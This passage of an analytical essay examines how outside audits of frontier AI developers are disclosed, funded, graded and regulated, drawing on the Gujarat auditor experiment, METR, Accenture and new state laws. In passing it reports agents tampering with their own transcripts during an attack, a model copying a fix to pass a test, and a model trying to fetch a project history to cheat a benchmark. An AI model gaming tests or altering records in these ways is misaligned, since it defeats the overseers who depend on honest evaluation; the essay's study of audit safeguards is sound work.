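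Kirgis and colleagues think anonymisation and gated access can address concerns about contamination, trade secrets and privacy. They want developers to release the logs behind their published scores by default, with restrictions where appropriate. That seems right for most benchmark runs. The public will probably never see the logs from the most dangerous tests, so the important question for those tests is how much can be checked without them.

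### What partial disclosure restores

The table compares six partial remedies by the checks they allow on the original runs.

| What the auditor or developer provides | Recount | Another definition | Unexpected behaviour | Typical quotations | Harness and grader faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated access to all logs | Yes, for those admitted | Yes, for those admitted | Yes, for those admitted | Yes, for those admitted | Yes, for those admitted |
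| A random sample of transcripts | Estimate only | Within the sample | If common | Roughly | If common |
| Results for each task and run | Scores only | In part | No | No | Suspicious tasks only |
| Rubrics and scanner outputs | Flags only | In part | No | In part | Seldom |
| A cryptographic commitment | No | No | No | No | No |
| A repeat by a second auditor | New runs only | New runs only | New runs only | New runs only | If they recur |

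Under **gated access**, approved outsiders read the full logs in a place or system that the owner controls. It is the only one of the six that allows every check, and it suits hazardous material well. Everyone else has to trust the people admitted, who may be few, short of time, or restricted in what they can say afterwards. The people admitted also can't tell from the logs alone whether the owner has provided all of them.

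Publishing a random sample of transcripts gives the public something to read and shows whether the auditor's excerpts are typical. It works for common behaviour, but a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000 would be absent from 74% of samples of 300. Readers also need to know that the sample was random. If 1% of runs show misbehaviour, about one sample in 20 would contain none of it, so a dishonest developer could keep drawing samples until it got a clean one. If the developer also withholds 15 of the 300 transcripts as too dangerous to publish, all 15 might show misbehaviour, and the true share in the sample could be up to five percentage points higher than the share readers can see.

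**Results for each task and run** would take little work to publish. A table showing the result of every attempt, and marking those judged to be cheating, would let readers recalculate METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol or try a fourth method. They could also look for tasks that every model fails, which is how the study of τ-Bench began. The auditor can replace the names of secret tasks with codes, so there is little reason to withhold the table. But the table can't show how a run passed, so the copied login repair would look like any other success.

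**Rubrics and scanner outputs** show what the auditor counted. A published rubric would show, for example, that "tool use failure" meant different things on different benchmarks. If the outputs include the scanner's explanations, readers can catch some false flags, such as the case where GPT-5.4 treated the customer as having leaked an answer. Readers would still need the transcripts to find what the scanner missed, because the published output for those cases is just a "no". The explanations may also need redaction, because they tend to quote sensitive passages.

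A cryptographic commitment protects logs against later tampering without revealing them. The owner runs each transcript through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string, and nobody can in practice work backwards from the string to the file. The owner then hashes these strings together in pairs and repeats the process with the results until one string is left, which it publishes. Anyone later shown a transcript can check that it belonged to the original set and has not been changed since. For a set of 10,000 transcripts, the check requires only about 14 of the intermediate strings.

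Readers can't learn what the logs contain from the commitment, so by itself it allows none of the five checks. It also can't show that the logs were accurate or complete when the owner committed to them. In the Hugging Face incident, agents altered their own transcripts during the runs, so a later commitment would have preserved the alterations.

A second auditor can repeat a test without the original logs. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reran two versions of SWE-bench in a stricter harness. It deleted each project's history before the agent started, restored it only for grading, and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. It described "a growing gap" between the resulting scores and those from the ordinary harness. A comparison like this can expose a faulty harness even if the original tester publishes nothing. Cursor has an interest in the result,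 though, since it recommends its own private benchmark as an alternative.

The second auditor also has to read the new transcripts, because closing one shortcut may lead the model to try another. Poolside, which develops coding models, removed the history from its copies of the projects. Its paper *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a run in which a model then tried to download the project from GitHub and search its history there. The download failed, but a score alone would not have revealed the attempt.

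A repeat also requires the same model, which can be hard to get. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with a different version under the same name without telling users. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack before the outside researchers arrived. Rare events may not happen again either. If a model does something alarming once in 1,000 runs, a second auditor who does 500 runs has a 61% chance of missing it, and readers might wrongly take the clean result as a refutation.

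Several of the remedies work better together. A developer could commit to its complete set of transcripts and publish how many there are. A public lottery could then pick 500 for a second auditor to read under gated access. That auditor would publish how many cases the first auditor missed, which would give readers an independent estimate of the error rate without showing them any dangerous or secret text. The developer could still leave runs out before committing. To detect that, the second auditor would need another record to compare with the transcripts, such as the computing bills for the test.

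## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most AI audits the developer chooses the auditor, and in some it also pays them. This arrangement can distort a verdict even if nobody writes anything false. A second auditor can correct the first one's mistakes only if the developer doesn't control both.

### How an honest verdict can mislead

Suppose five equally competent auditors would honestly estimate the chance that a model causes some harm at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If the developer invites the auditor whose past reports were mildest, the public reads 1%, even though the five estimates average 3%. Paying that auditor from another source would not help, because the distortion comes from the developer choosing the auditor.

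The developer also decides how long the auditor has. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Even if SecureBio's findings are all correct, readers can learn less about the model from them than they could have from a full test. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the rush on the companies, which he said "have all the bargaining power".

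An auditor that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to word its findings gently. Wijk and colleagues say METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this was one of the concerns that affected how they drafted the Hugging Face report. An auditor with no financial interest could share that concern, and readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

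### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. Certain industrial plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator.

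The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The control plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the treatment plants, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent technical staff to repeat a random selection of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
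- In the second year, they also linked the auditors' pay to how accurate the back-checks showed their reports to be.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at control plants, so they could compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. The ordinary system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59% did.

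Duflo and colleagues found that auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In its summary for managers, Harvard Business School reversed the comparison and described audits as "80% more likely" to be falsely rosy when the factory chose and paid the auditor. That would be a much smaller effect. If the treatment auditors made 10 false reports, the same number of ordinary audits would contain 50 according to the original finding, but only 18 according to the summary.

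Emissions from plants in the treatment group also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants), mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Their operators presumably expected the regulator to act on an accurate report.

Even infrequent back-checks can deter cheating. If staff repeat one measurement in five at random, they have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten that an auditor falsified (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But the treatment combined back-checks with random assignment of auditors and central payment from the start, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed, or whether central payment alone would have had the same result.

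### How much applies to AI

All three basic changes could be adapted to AI audits. A fund could pay the auditors, an outside body could assign them, and a second reader could check the first reader's work by labelling a random sample of the same transcripts.

AI auditing lacks some of the conditions that helped the trial succeed. The plants had to accept an audit, whereas an AI developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can stop taking part. The trial also had hundreds of plants, but there are only a few leading AI developers and, by one estimate reported by NPR, a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Many of these organisations are specialised, so a random draw could assign a biology group to investigate hacking.

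Pollution is also easier to measure again than AI risk, because a smokestack reading has a unit and a legal limit, unlike a verdict that risk is "very low but not negligible". Two honest AI auditors can disagree about whether a transcript shows deception, so a back-check that contradicted the auditor would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than in the trial. Linking pay to agreement with the checker, as the trial did in its second year, might even lead auditors to guess what the checker would say.

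Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because plants had reason to respond to them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

Another difference is that Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers to keep their clients, while nobody has documented similar misconduct among the main AI auditors. The trial is therefore good evidence that dependence pushes auditors towards the client's preferred answer, but it doesn't show how strong this effect is in AI.

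### Free credits and paid consultants

OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, as direct payment, free use of its models, or both. Some decline it, and OpenAI never makes payment depend on the results. That removes the direct financial incentive to report favorable results, but an assessor who wants the next contract may still have a reason to soften its findings.

METR doesn't accept money from the companies it assesses. It does accept API credits, which let it use a company's models for free, and it used $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation. METR can't pay salaries with credits, so they are less tempting than a fee. However, NPR reported that METR has acknowledged that the credits and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

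A donor could buy the credits instead, but no donor can buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. The Hugging Face team also needed OpenAI to raise its usage limits and switch off the model's filters. By refusing payment, METR avoids depending on developers for money, but it still depends on them for access, which matters more. Working unpaid also doesn't guarantee an auditor full control of the text. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final version.

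Anthropic has closer commercial ties with Accenture, a consulting company. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times.

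Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, formed under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, publishing it could hurt Accenture's sales. That conflict of interest would remain even if someone else paid Faculty's fee. NPR found that the companies did not acknowledge or address it in their press releases.

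In Accenture's favor, Anthropic says the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. The partnership isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A large consultancy could also survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing access to every leading model. But Accenture may not be willing to risk that loss, and it has more of Anthropic's business to lose than a nonprofit that takes no fee. Anthropic seems to regard direct payment as temporary, since it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

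### What the evaluators asked for

On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter about such ties. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that AI companies should not own or govern their embedded evaluators or have "other significant commercial business with them". It also rules out any payment that depends on the findings. Given the joint business group, it is hard to see how Accenture could meet the condition on other commercial business.

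The letter asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. It doesn't object to payment itself, so fees from OpenAI would be acceptable. More than 100 people initially signed it, all in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

Other signatories lead organisations, such as Transluce, that do this kind of work and would benefit from a rule that kept large consultancies out. This interest is a reason to examine their argument carefully, but the Gujarat results support its central point. The rule could also restrict the nonprofits. Apollo Research, for example, advertises a product called Watcher on its website. If a leading AI developer became a major customer, Apollo would face the same objection as Accenture.

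### Are the nonprofits independent?

Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the letter's standard of independence is too weak. He says billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which set up the organisations that claim to evaluate those companies independently. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk.

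Bak-Coleman adds that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked at a charity connected with effective altruism. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil company money reached an environmental inspector through a charity.

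David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who doubt that METR is independent, given its links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. That addresses direct payment, but not Bak-Coleman's concern about investors who give through charities.

The test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Some reasonable outsiders would trust METR less after learning this.

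How readers should adjust for an auditor's funding is less clear. An investor in an AI company would prefer reassuring reports, but a donor who fears AI may be more receptive to alarming ones. Bak-Coleman shows that the connections exist, but he doesn't identify a finding that they changed. He says his point concerns the structure and how legitimate it looks to the public. That point doesn't require such an example, but a reader deciding whether to believe a particular report needs one.

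Staffing an audit with people who have no connections would also be hard. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. This is a good defence of hiring former AI company employees, but a weaker one of assigning someone to audit a company where a close friend works.

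### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need employees who will talk to them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers who later criticised its November agreements. OpenAI disputes their accounts of why it fired them, according to the NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026).

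Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

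Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI says that an investigation found all three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. It told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Its public statement, quoted in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" but doesn't describe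 it.

The public evidence can't settle who is right. Wang's account supports OpenAI on one point, because she says the reason it gave her had nothing to do with evaluators. METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but declined to comment. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself, though he also thinks its record gives outsiders good reason for suspicion.

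The dismissals could make audits worse even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who hears that a colleague was dismissed over conversations with METR, and doesn't know what he did wrong, has good reason to say less to the next auditor. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company might search their personal phones. This account is secondhand and comes from one side, but whether or not it is accurate, OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by setting clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as the three had asked.

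Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations.

### Evidence that only invited auditors can get

Defenders of voluntary access usually reply to critics that, despite its faults, it produces evidence nobody else could get. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Without OpenAI's invitation, outsiders could not have read the 1,300 transcripts or discovered how the agents had organised themselves.

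Access is valuable, but it doesn't show that the auditors are independent. A dependent auditor can still find important facts, though its findings don't all deserve the same weight. An invited auditor's relationship with the developer is a reason to believe it more when it reports something the developer would rather not publish, such as 700 agents joining an attack, and a reason to ask for evidence when it reports something reassuring. If the suspected bias comes from donors who fear AI, there is more reason to believe reassuring findings and to ask for evidence of alarming ones.

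### Remedies

The table compares four common proposals, along with the back-checks used in Gujarat.

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | No single developer controls the auditor's income | The developer still chooses the auditor and grants access |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer can't choose the mildest auditor | The developer can still restrict access or withdraw |
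| Rotation | The auditor can't hope for an immediate renewal | The auditor may want to be invited back later |
| Ban on other business | The auditor has no sales to protect | Fees, donors, personal ties and the need for access |
| Back-checks | Someone may discover careless or slanted work | The second auditor needs access too |

Pooled funding is the least controversial option, since Anthropic also favours it in the long term. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund modelled on the German TÜV inspection organisations. The first of these began as an association, founded by more than 20 entrepreneurs, that both inspected and insured steam boilers, so it stood to lose money if a boiler it had approved exploded. An AI fund would have that incentive only if it also insured developers against harm. It would also need contributions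 that a developer couldn't withhold after a bad report.

Having a third party assign auditors would stop developers from choosing their own, which changing the funding alone can't do. The third party could draw at random, but only from auditors qualified for each kind of test. Developers would have legitimate objections to some candidates, such as someone about to join a competitor. They could state those objections publicly and let the third party decide.

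Rotation suits AI less well, because there are few auditors and each needs time to learn how a company works. It could also reduce auditors' freedom, since Anthropic reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports and frequent rotation would keep giving the work to evaluators with the least control over what they publish. The proposed rule against working at two developers at once would make this worse, because each auditor would depend on one company at a time.

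A **ban on other business** is the easiest to adopt now, because developers can apply it when they choose an auditor. It would exclude Accenture and probably most large consultancies, which is a drawback in a field with so few people. Developers could still hire those firms as advisers without calling their work independent.

Developers could also agree to longer contracts with auditors that they can't cancel because of a finding. Transluce, for example, may have to write the report on its six-week project before it knows whether OpenAI will go ahead with the planned follow-up. A guaranteed term of two or three years would let an auditor publish several critical reports before it had to think about renewal.

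## Standards and laws for audit reports

A company usually pays the accountants who audit its financial statements, yet investors rely on the accountants' opinion without seeing the evidence behind it. Investors can do this because the opinion has a standard meaning and someone else can examine the auditor's work. AI audits mostly lack both of these safeguards, though several proposed standards and a few new laws would partly provide them.

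### Why investors don't need the working papers

In a financial audit, the company publishes its accounts and the auditor publishes an opinion on them. The working papers, in which the auditor records the evidence, stay private. Investors are therefore in a similar position to readers of an AI audit. However, investors can read the full accounts, whereas an AI developer may redact the risk report its auditor reviewed.

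Accountants recognise two levels of confidence. An ordinary annual audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no error large enough to affect a reader's decisions. To reach it, the auditor tests transactions and confirms balances with outsiders such as banks. A cheaper review gives limited assurance. The reviewer mainly questions managers and looks for inconsistent figures, then reports only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong. A reader who knows these two terms can tell roughly how much work the accountant did.

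Auditors must also document their work well enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what they did, what they found and how they reached their conclusion. In the United States, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) read the working papers of selected audits, and the board can punish firms for bad work. Investors who lose money because of a negligent or dishonest audit can sometimes sue. Investors don't have to read the working papers themselves, because the auditor knows that an inspector or a court might read them.

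If a company withholds important evidence from a financial auditor, the auditor has to qualify the opinion or, in serious cases, decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to similarly draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without adequate justification. But under the terms of their pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose even the existence of a redaction.

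AI auditors have no standard wording for stating how confident they are in their conclusions. METR's phrase "very low but not negligible" describes the risk, and readers have to read the full review to learn how good the evidence was. No outside body routinely inspects AI auditors' records, and some auditors would have few records to inspect. The Hugging Face researchers, for instance, lost access to the logs when they left OpenAI's offices.

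The immediate liability risk is that a developer sues an auditor over a critical report. Auditors have far less money than developers, so they may sensibly turn down work on the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest a "safe harbor", a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They warn that a badly drafted safe harbor could leave nobody liable for harm that an audit should have prevented.

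### The accountants' rule for summaries

Accountants have a separate standard for condensed accounts, International Standard on Auditing 810. An auditor may report on a summary only after auditing the full accounts it came from. The auditor checks that the summary isn't misleading and that readers can normally get the full accounts without difficulty. The auditor then gives an opinion only on whether the summary is consistent with the full accounts. An auditor who qualified the opinion on the full accounts must say so in the report on the summary. The auditor must also warn in that report that the summary is no substitute for the full accounts.

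Under a similar rule, a summary of METR's review on automated research would have had to mention METR's objections to Anthropic's evidence as well as its agreement. Greenblatt's short account of the Hugging Face investigation would probably have needed to mention that an AI model did most of the reading.

Brundage and colleagues propose that a developer could publish a summary of the audit report with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair. This would help but would be weaker than the accountants' rule. Anyone who doubts a summary of a company's accounts can normally read the accounts, but only a small group can read the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring, so other readers would have to trust the auditor's judgment of what makes a summary fair.

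### Where financial audits fail even so

The energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard both collapsed in accounting scandals after auditors approved their accounts. Brundage and colleagues cite both as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. The United States tightened its rules after Enron, but the paper says that conflicts of interest persist and that auditors can follow every procedure and still miss a problem that affects the whole company.

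Many investors also believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise less than that. This mismatch is known as the expectations gap. It is probably wider in AI, where "independently tested" can mean four business days with a model or several months inside the company.

Wirecard reported about €1.9 billion in cash that did not exist. A financial auditor can in principle check a cash balance with the bank, but an AI auditor often has no comparable outside source, because the developer holds the model, the transcripts and the records of how it used them. Adopting the paperwork of financial audits would not give AI auditors an outside source.

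### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers would know how much confidence an audit supports. At each level, auditors have all the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main evidence and access | Confidence it is meant to support | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, its chain of thought, written statements by the company, a few internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problem in one system | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
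| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety arguments, interviews across departments | The conclusion rests mainly on evidence the auditor gathered, which should expose negligence and selective reporting | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The internals of all models, detailed logs, training data, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
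| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company actively tries to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. The Hugging Face team used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol just to read transcripts, which is as much as the paper allows for an entire AAL-1 audit.

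An assurance level describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the model, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

In the paper's examples, an AAL-1 auditor might write after three weeks of testing that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This resembles the limited assurance of a financial review, and Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not count as an audit in some other fields. An AAL-2 auditor might report having independently reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure. In the invented login run, an AAL-1 auditor could accept the developer's word that the model had passed. An AAL-2 auditor would read some of the logs and repeat some of the tests, and would discover the copied repair if that run was among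 them.

The higher levels are also meant to rule out what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about what was examined. For example, an auditor might test the public model carefully while the company uses a riskier one internally, or the company might relax a filter after the audit, so that the verdict no longer applies to the system in use. AAL-2 auditors must therefore check that the model they test is the one the company has deployed, and AAL-3 auditors monitor continuously for changes.

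In January 2026, the paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, AAL-2 should be achievable by mid-2026 with some investment. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but described both dates as uncertain and dependent on significant investment soon.

Placing real audits on the scale takes judgement. Brundage and colleagues themselves count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, which fits how much METR relied on Anthropic's answers. The other two placements here are not theirs:

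- The Hugging Face investigation seems closest to AAL-1. The researchers had the kind of transcripts and interviews expected at AAL-2, but they had only six days, could not run the main model and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. The scale also suits an investigation of one incident poorly, because its authors designed it for audits of companies.
- METR's work inside Anthropic since October 2026 could reach AAL-2. Its access looks sufficient, so the level depends on whether METR repeats Anthropic's tests and checks most of its safety argument directly. AAL-3 is out of reach under the current terms, because it would require authority to examine anything and payment from a source other than the developer. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it can't examine everything.

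The Hugging Face case shows a weakness of the scale. An audit can have AAL-2 access but an AAL-1 timetable, and readers can't tell from a single grade which part was weak. Separate grades for time, access and independence would be more informative but harder to remember.

### Two templates for reports

An assurance level is useful only if the report also describes what the auditor did. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for this, which could be a separate document or part of a system card. The form has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

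To see how much of this information was already public, the researchers scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025. A report received 2 for covering a topic comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluation covered (1.25) and how it worked (1.15), but badly on access (0.35) and on how auditors were chosen and paid (0.15). Only seven reports covered access at all and only three covered the choice or payment of auditors, all minimally.

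These scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report that had no outside review could earn full marks under that heading by admitting this and justifying it. Many of the 20 reports were developers' own papers and system cards, so the averages are weaker evidence about independent auditors than the name "audit cards" might suggest.

OpenAI's May 2026 recommendations focus on the test itself. OpenAI recommends that auditors state which kind of claim the test supports, because a test of the most a model can do needs a different harness from a fair comparison of two models. It also recommends that the report describe the tasks, the tested system and the limits on attempts, tokens and time, and explain how the auditor checked for problems such as reward hacking and refusals.

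| What the report should cover | Audit Cards | OpenAI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' expertise and background | Yes | Not listed |
| Who chose and paid the auditors | Yes | Not listed |
| Time and computing budget | Yes | Yes, including attempts, tokens and cost |
| Checks for cheating, refusals and faulty tasks | No separate heading | Yes, including how confirmed cases changed the result |
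| Transcript review | No separate heading | A review of samples in every assessment |
| Publication of logs | No separate heading | Not listed |
| When the result goes out of date | Yes | Not listed |

The two templates complement each other. In the login run, an audit card would show who had hired the auditor but might not reveal the copied repair. OpenAI's recommendations would require the auditor to check for shortcuts, and OpenAI specifically warns about project histories that contain the official fix. But the auditor could leave out of the report that it was the developer's business partner.

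OpenAI doesn't say how many samples an auditor should review. Ten clean transcripts are much weaker evidence than 1,000, so a report also needs to state how many transcripts the auditor read and how the auditor chose them.

OpenAI lets some evaluators read the chain of thought, but that gives readers nothing to check. Brundage and colleagues come closer to requiring usable records. They want auditors to document their methods and evidence so that another auditor with the full report and the same access could reproduce the key steps.

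### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Companies can ignore these templates, but starting in 2028, Illinois will require some of them to publish audit reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, calls it the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

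The audit requirement applies to a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

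The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's section on catastrophic risk, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework and to report on new models. Since the company sets its own danger thresholds in the framework, it could probably pass the audit with lax thresholds. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the auditor a reason to look at the evidence as well as the paperwork.

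Catastrophic risk means a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in specified ways such as a cyberattack. (NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) mistakenly gives the damage threshold as $1 million.) A clean audit would therefore give no information about many smaller harms, such as a chatbot that encourages one person to hurt themselves.

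The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The Act doesn't say whether this includes test logs. An auditor could argue that checking whether a company described its results honestly requires reading some transcripts. The company could reply that the auditor only has to confirm that the tests took place.

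The company may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict taking notes, copying materials or removing them. These rules protect trade secrets but make it hard for the auditor to keep working papers. A financial auditor who could not keep copies of the evidence would struggle to meet the profession's documentation rules.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with appropriate redactions, along with a high-level summary of the findings. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality allows. The state attorney general also receives a redacted copy. These terms are better than the OpenAI pilot's, but the company writes both the summary and the justifications. The Act doesn't require the auditor to confirm that either is fair, and the company can impose confidentiality rules that might stop the auditor from objecting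 in public.

The auditor must be competent in AI safety and sign the report. The Act bars payment that depends on the result and forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like Anthropic and Accenture's would count.

Auditors also have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria existed for auditing the most advanced AI. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to the bill for much the same reason. CBS News reports that the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. His reply addresses the concern about finding auditors, but not which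 standard they should apply.

An annual audit may also be too slow. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, or about three times between audits. The Act requires a company to report on each new model, including how far outside evaluators were involved, but does not require an audit of each report.

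Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $3 million maximum is 0.6% of the annual revenue at which a developer must start being audited, so large developers may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

### California, New York, Europe and Washington

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. CIO Dive's descriptions suggest that the laws provide a framework for voluntary audits.

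An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write auditing standards and set procedures for suspending or removing auditors from the register, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If auditors can't be suspended, bad ones can stay on the register and keep working. The signed law is only 1,669 words long, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so it can hardly contain detailed rules for conducting an audit.

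NPR Illinois and the law firm Latham & Watkins disagree on whether New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires an independent audit. NPR Illinois says a developer must have one audit when it becomes large enough to fall under the law. Latham & Watkins lists an audit as "not required" under both the RAISE Act and California's earlier safety law, SB 53. It says developers in both states only have to describe how they use outside assessors. The law firm is more likely to be right, since it compares the laws provision by provision.

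The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models, but doesn't generally require them to hire an outside auditor. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator.

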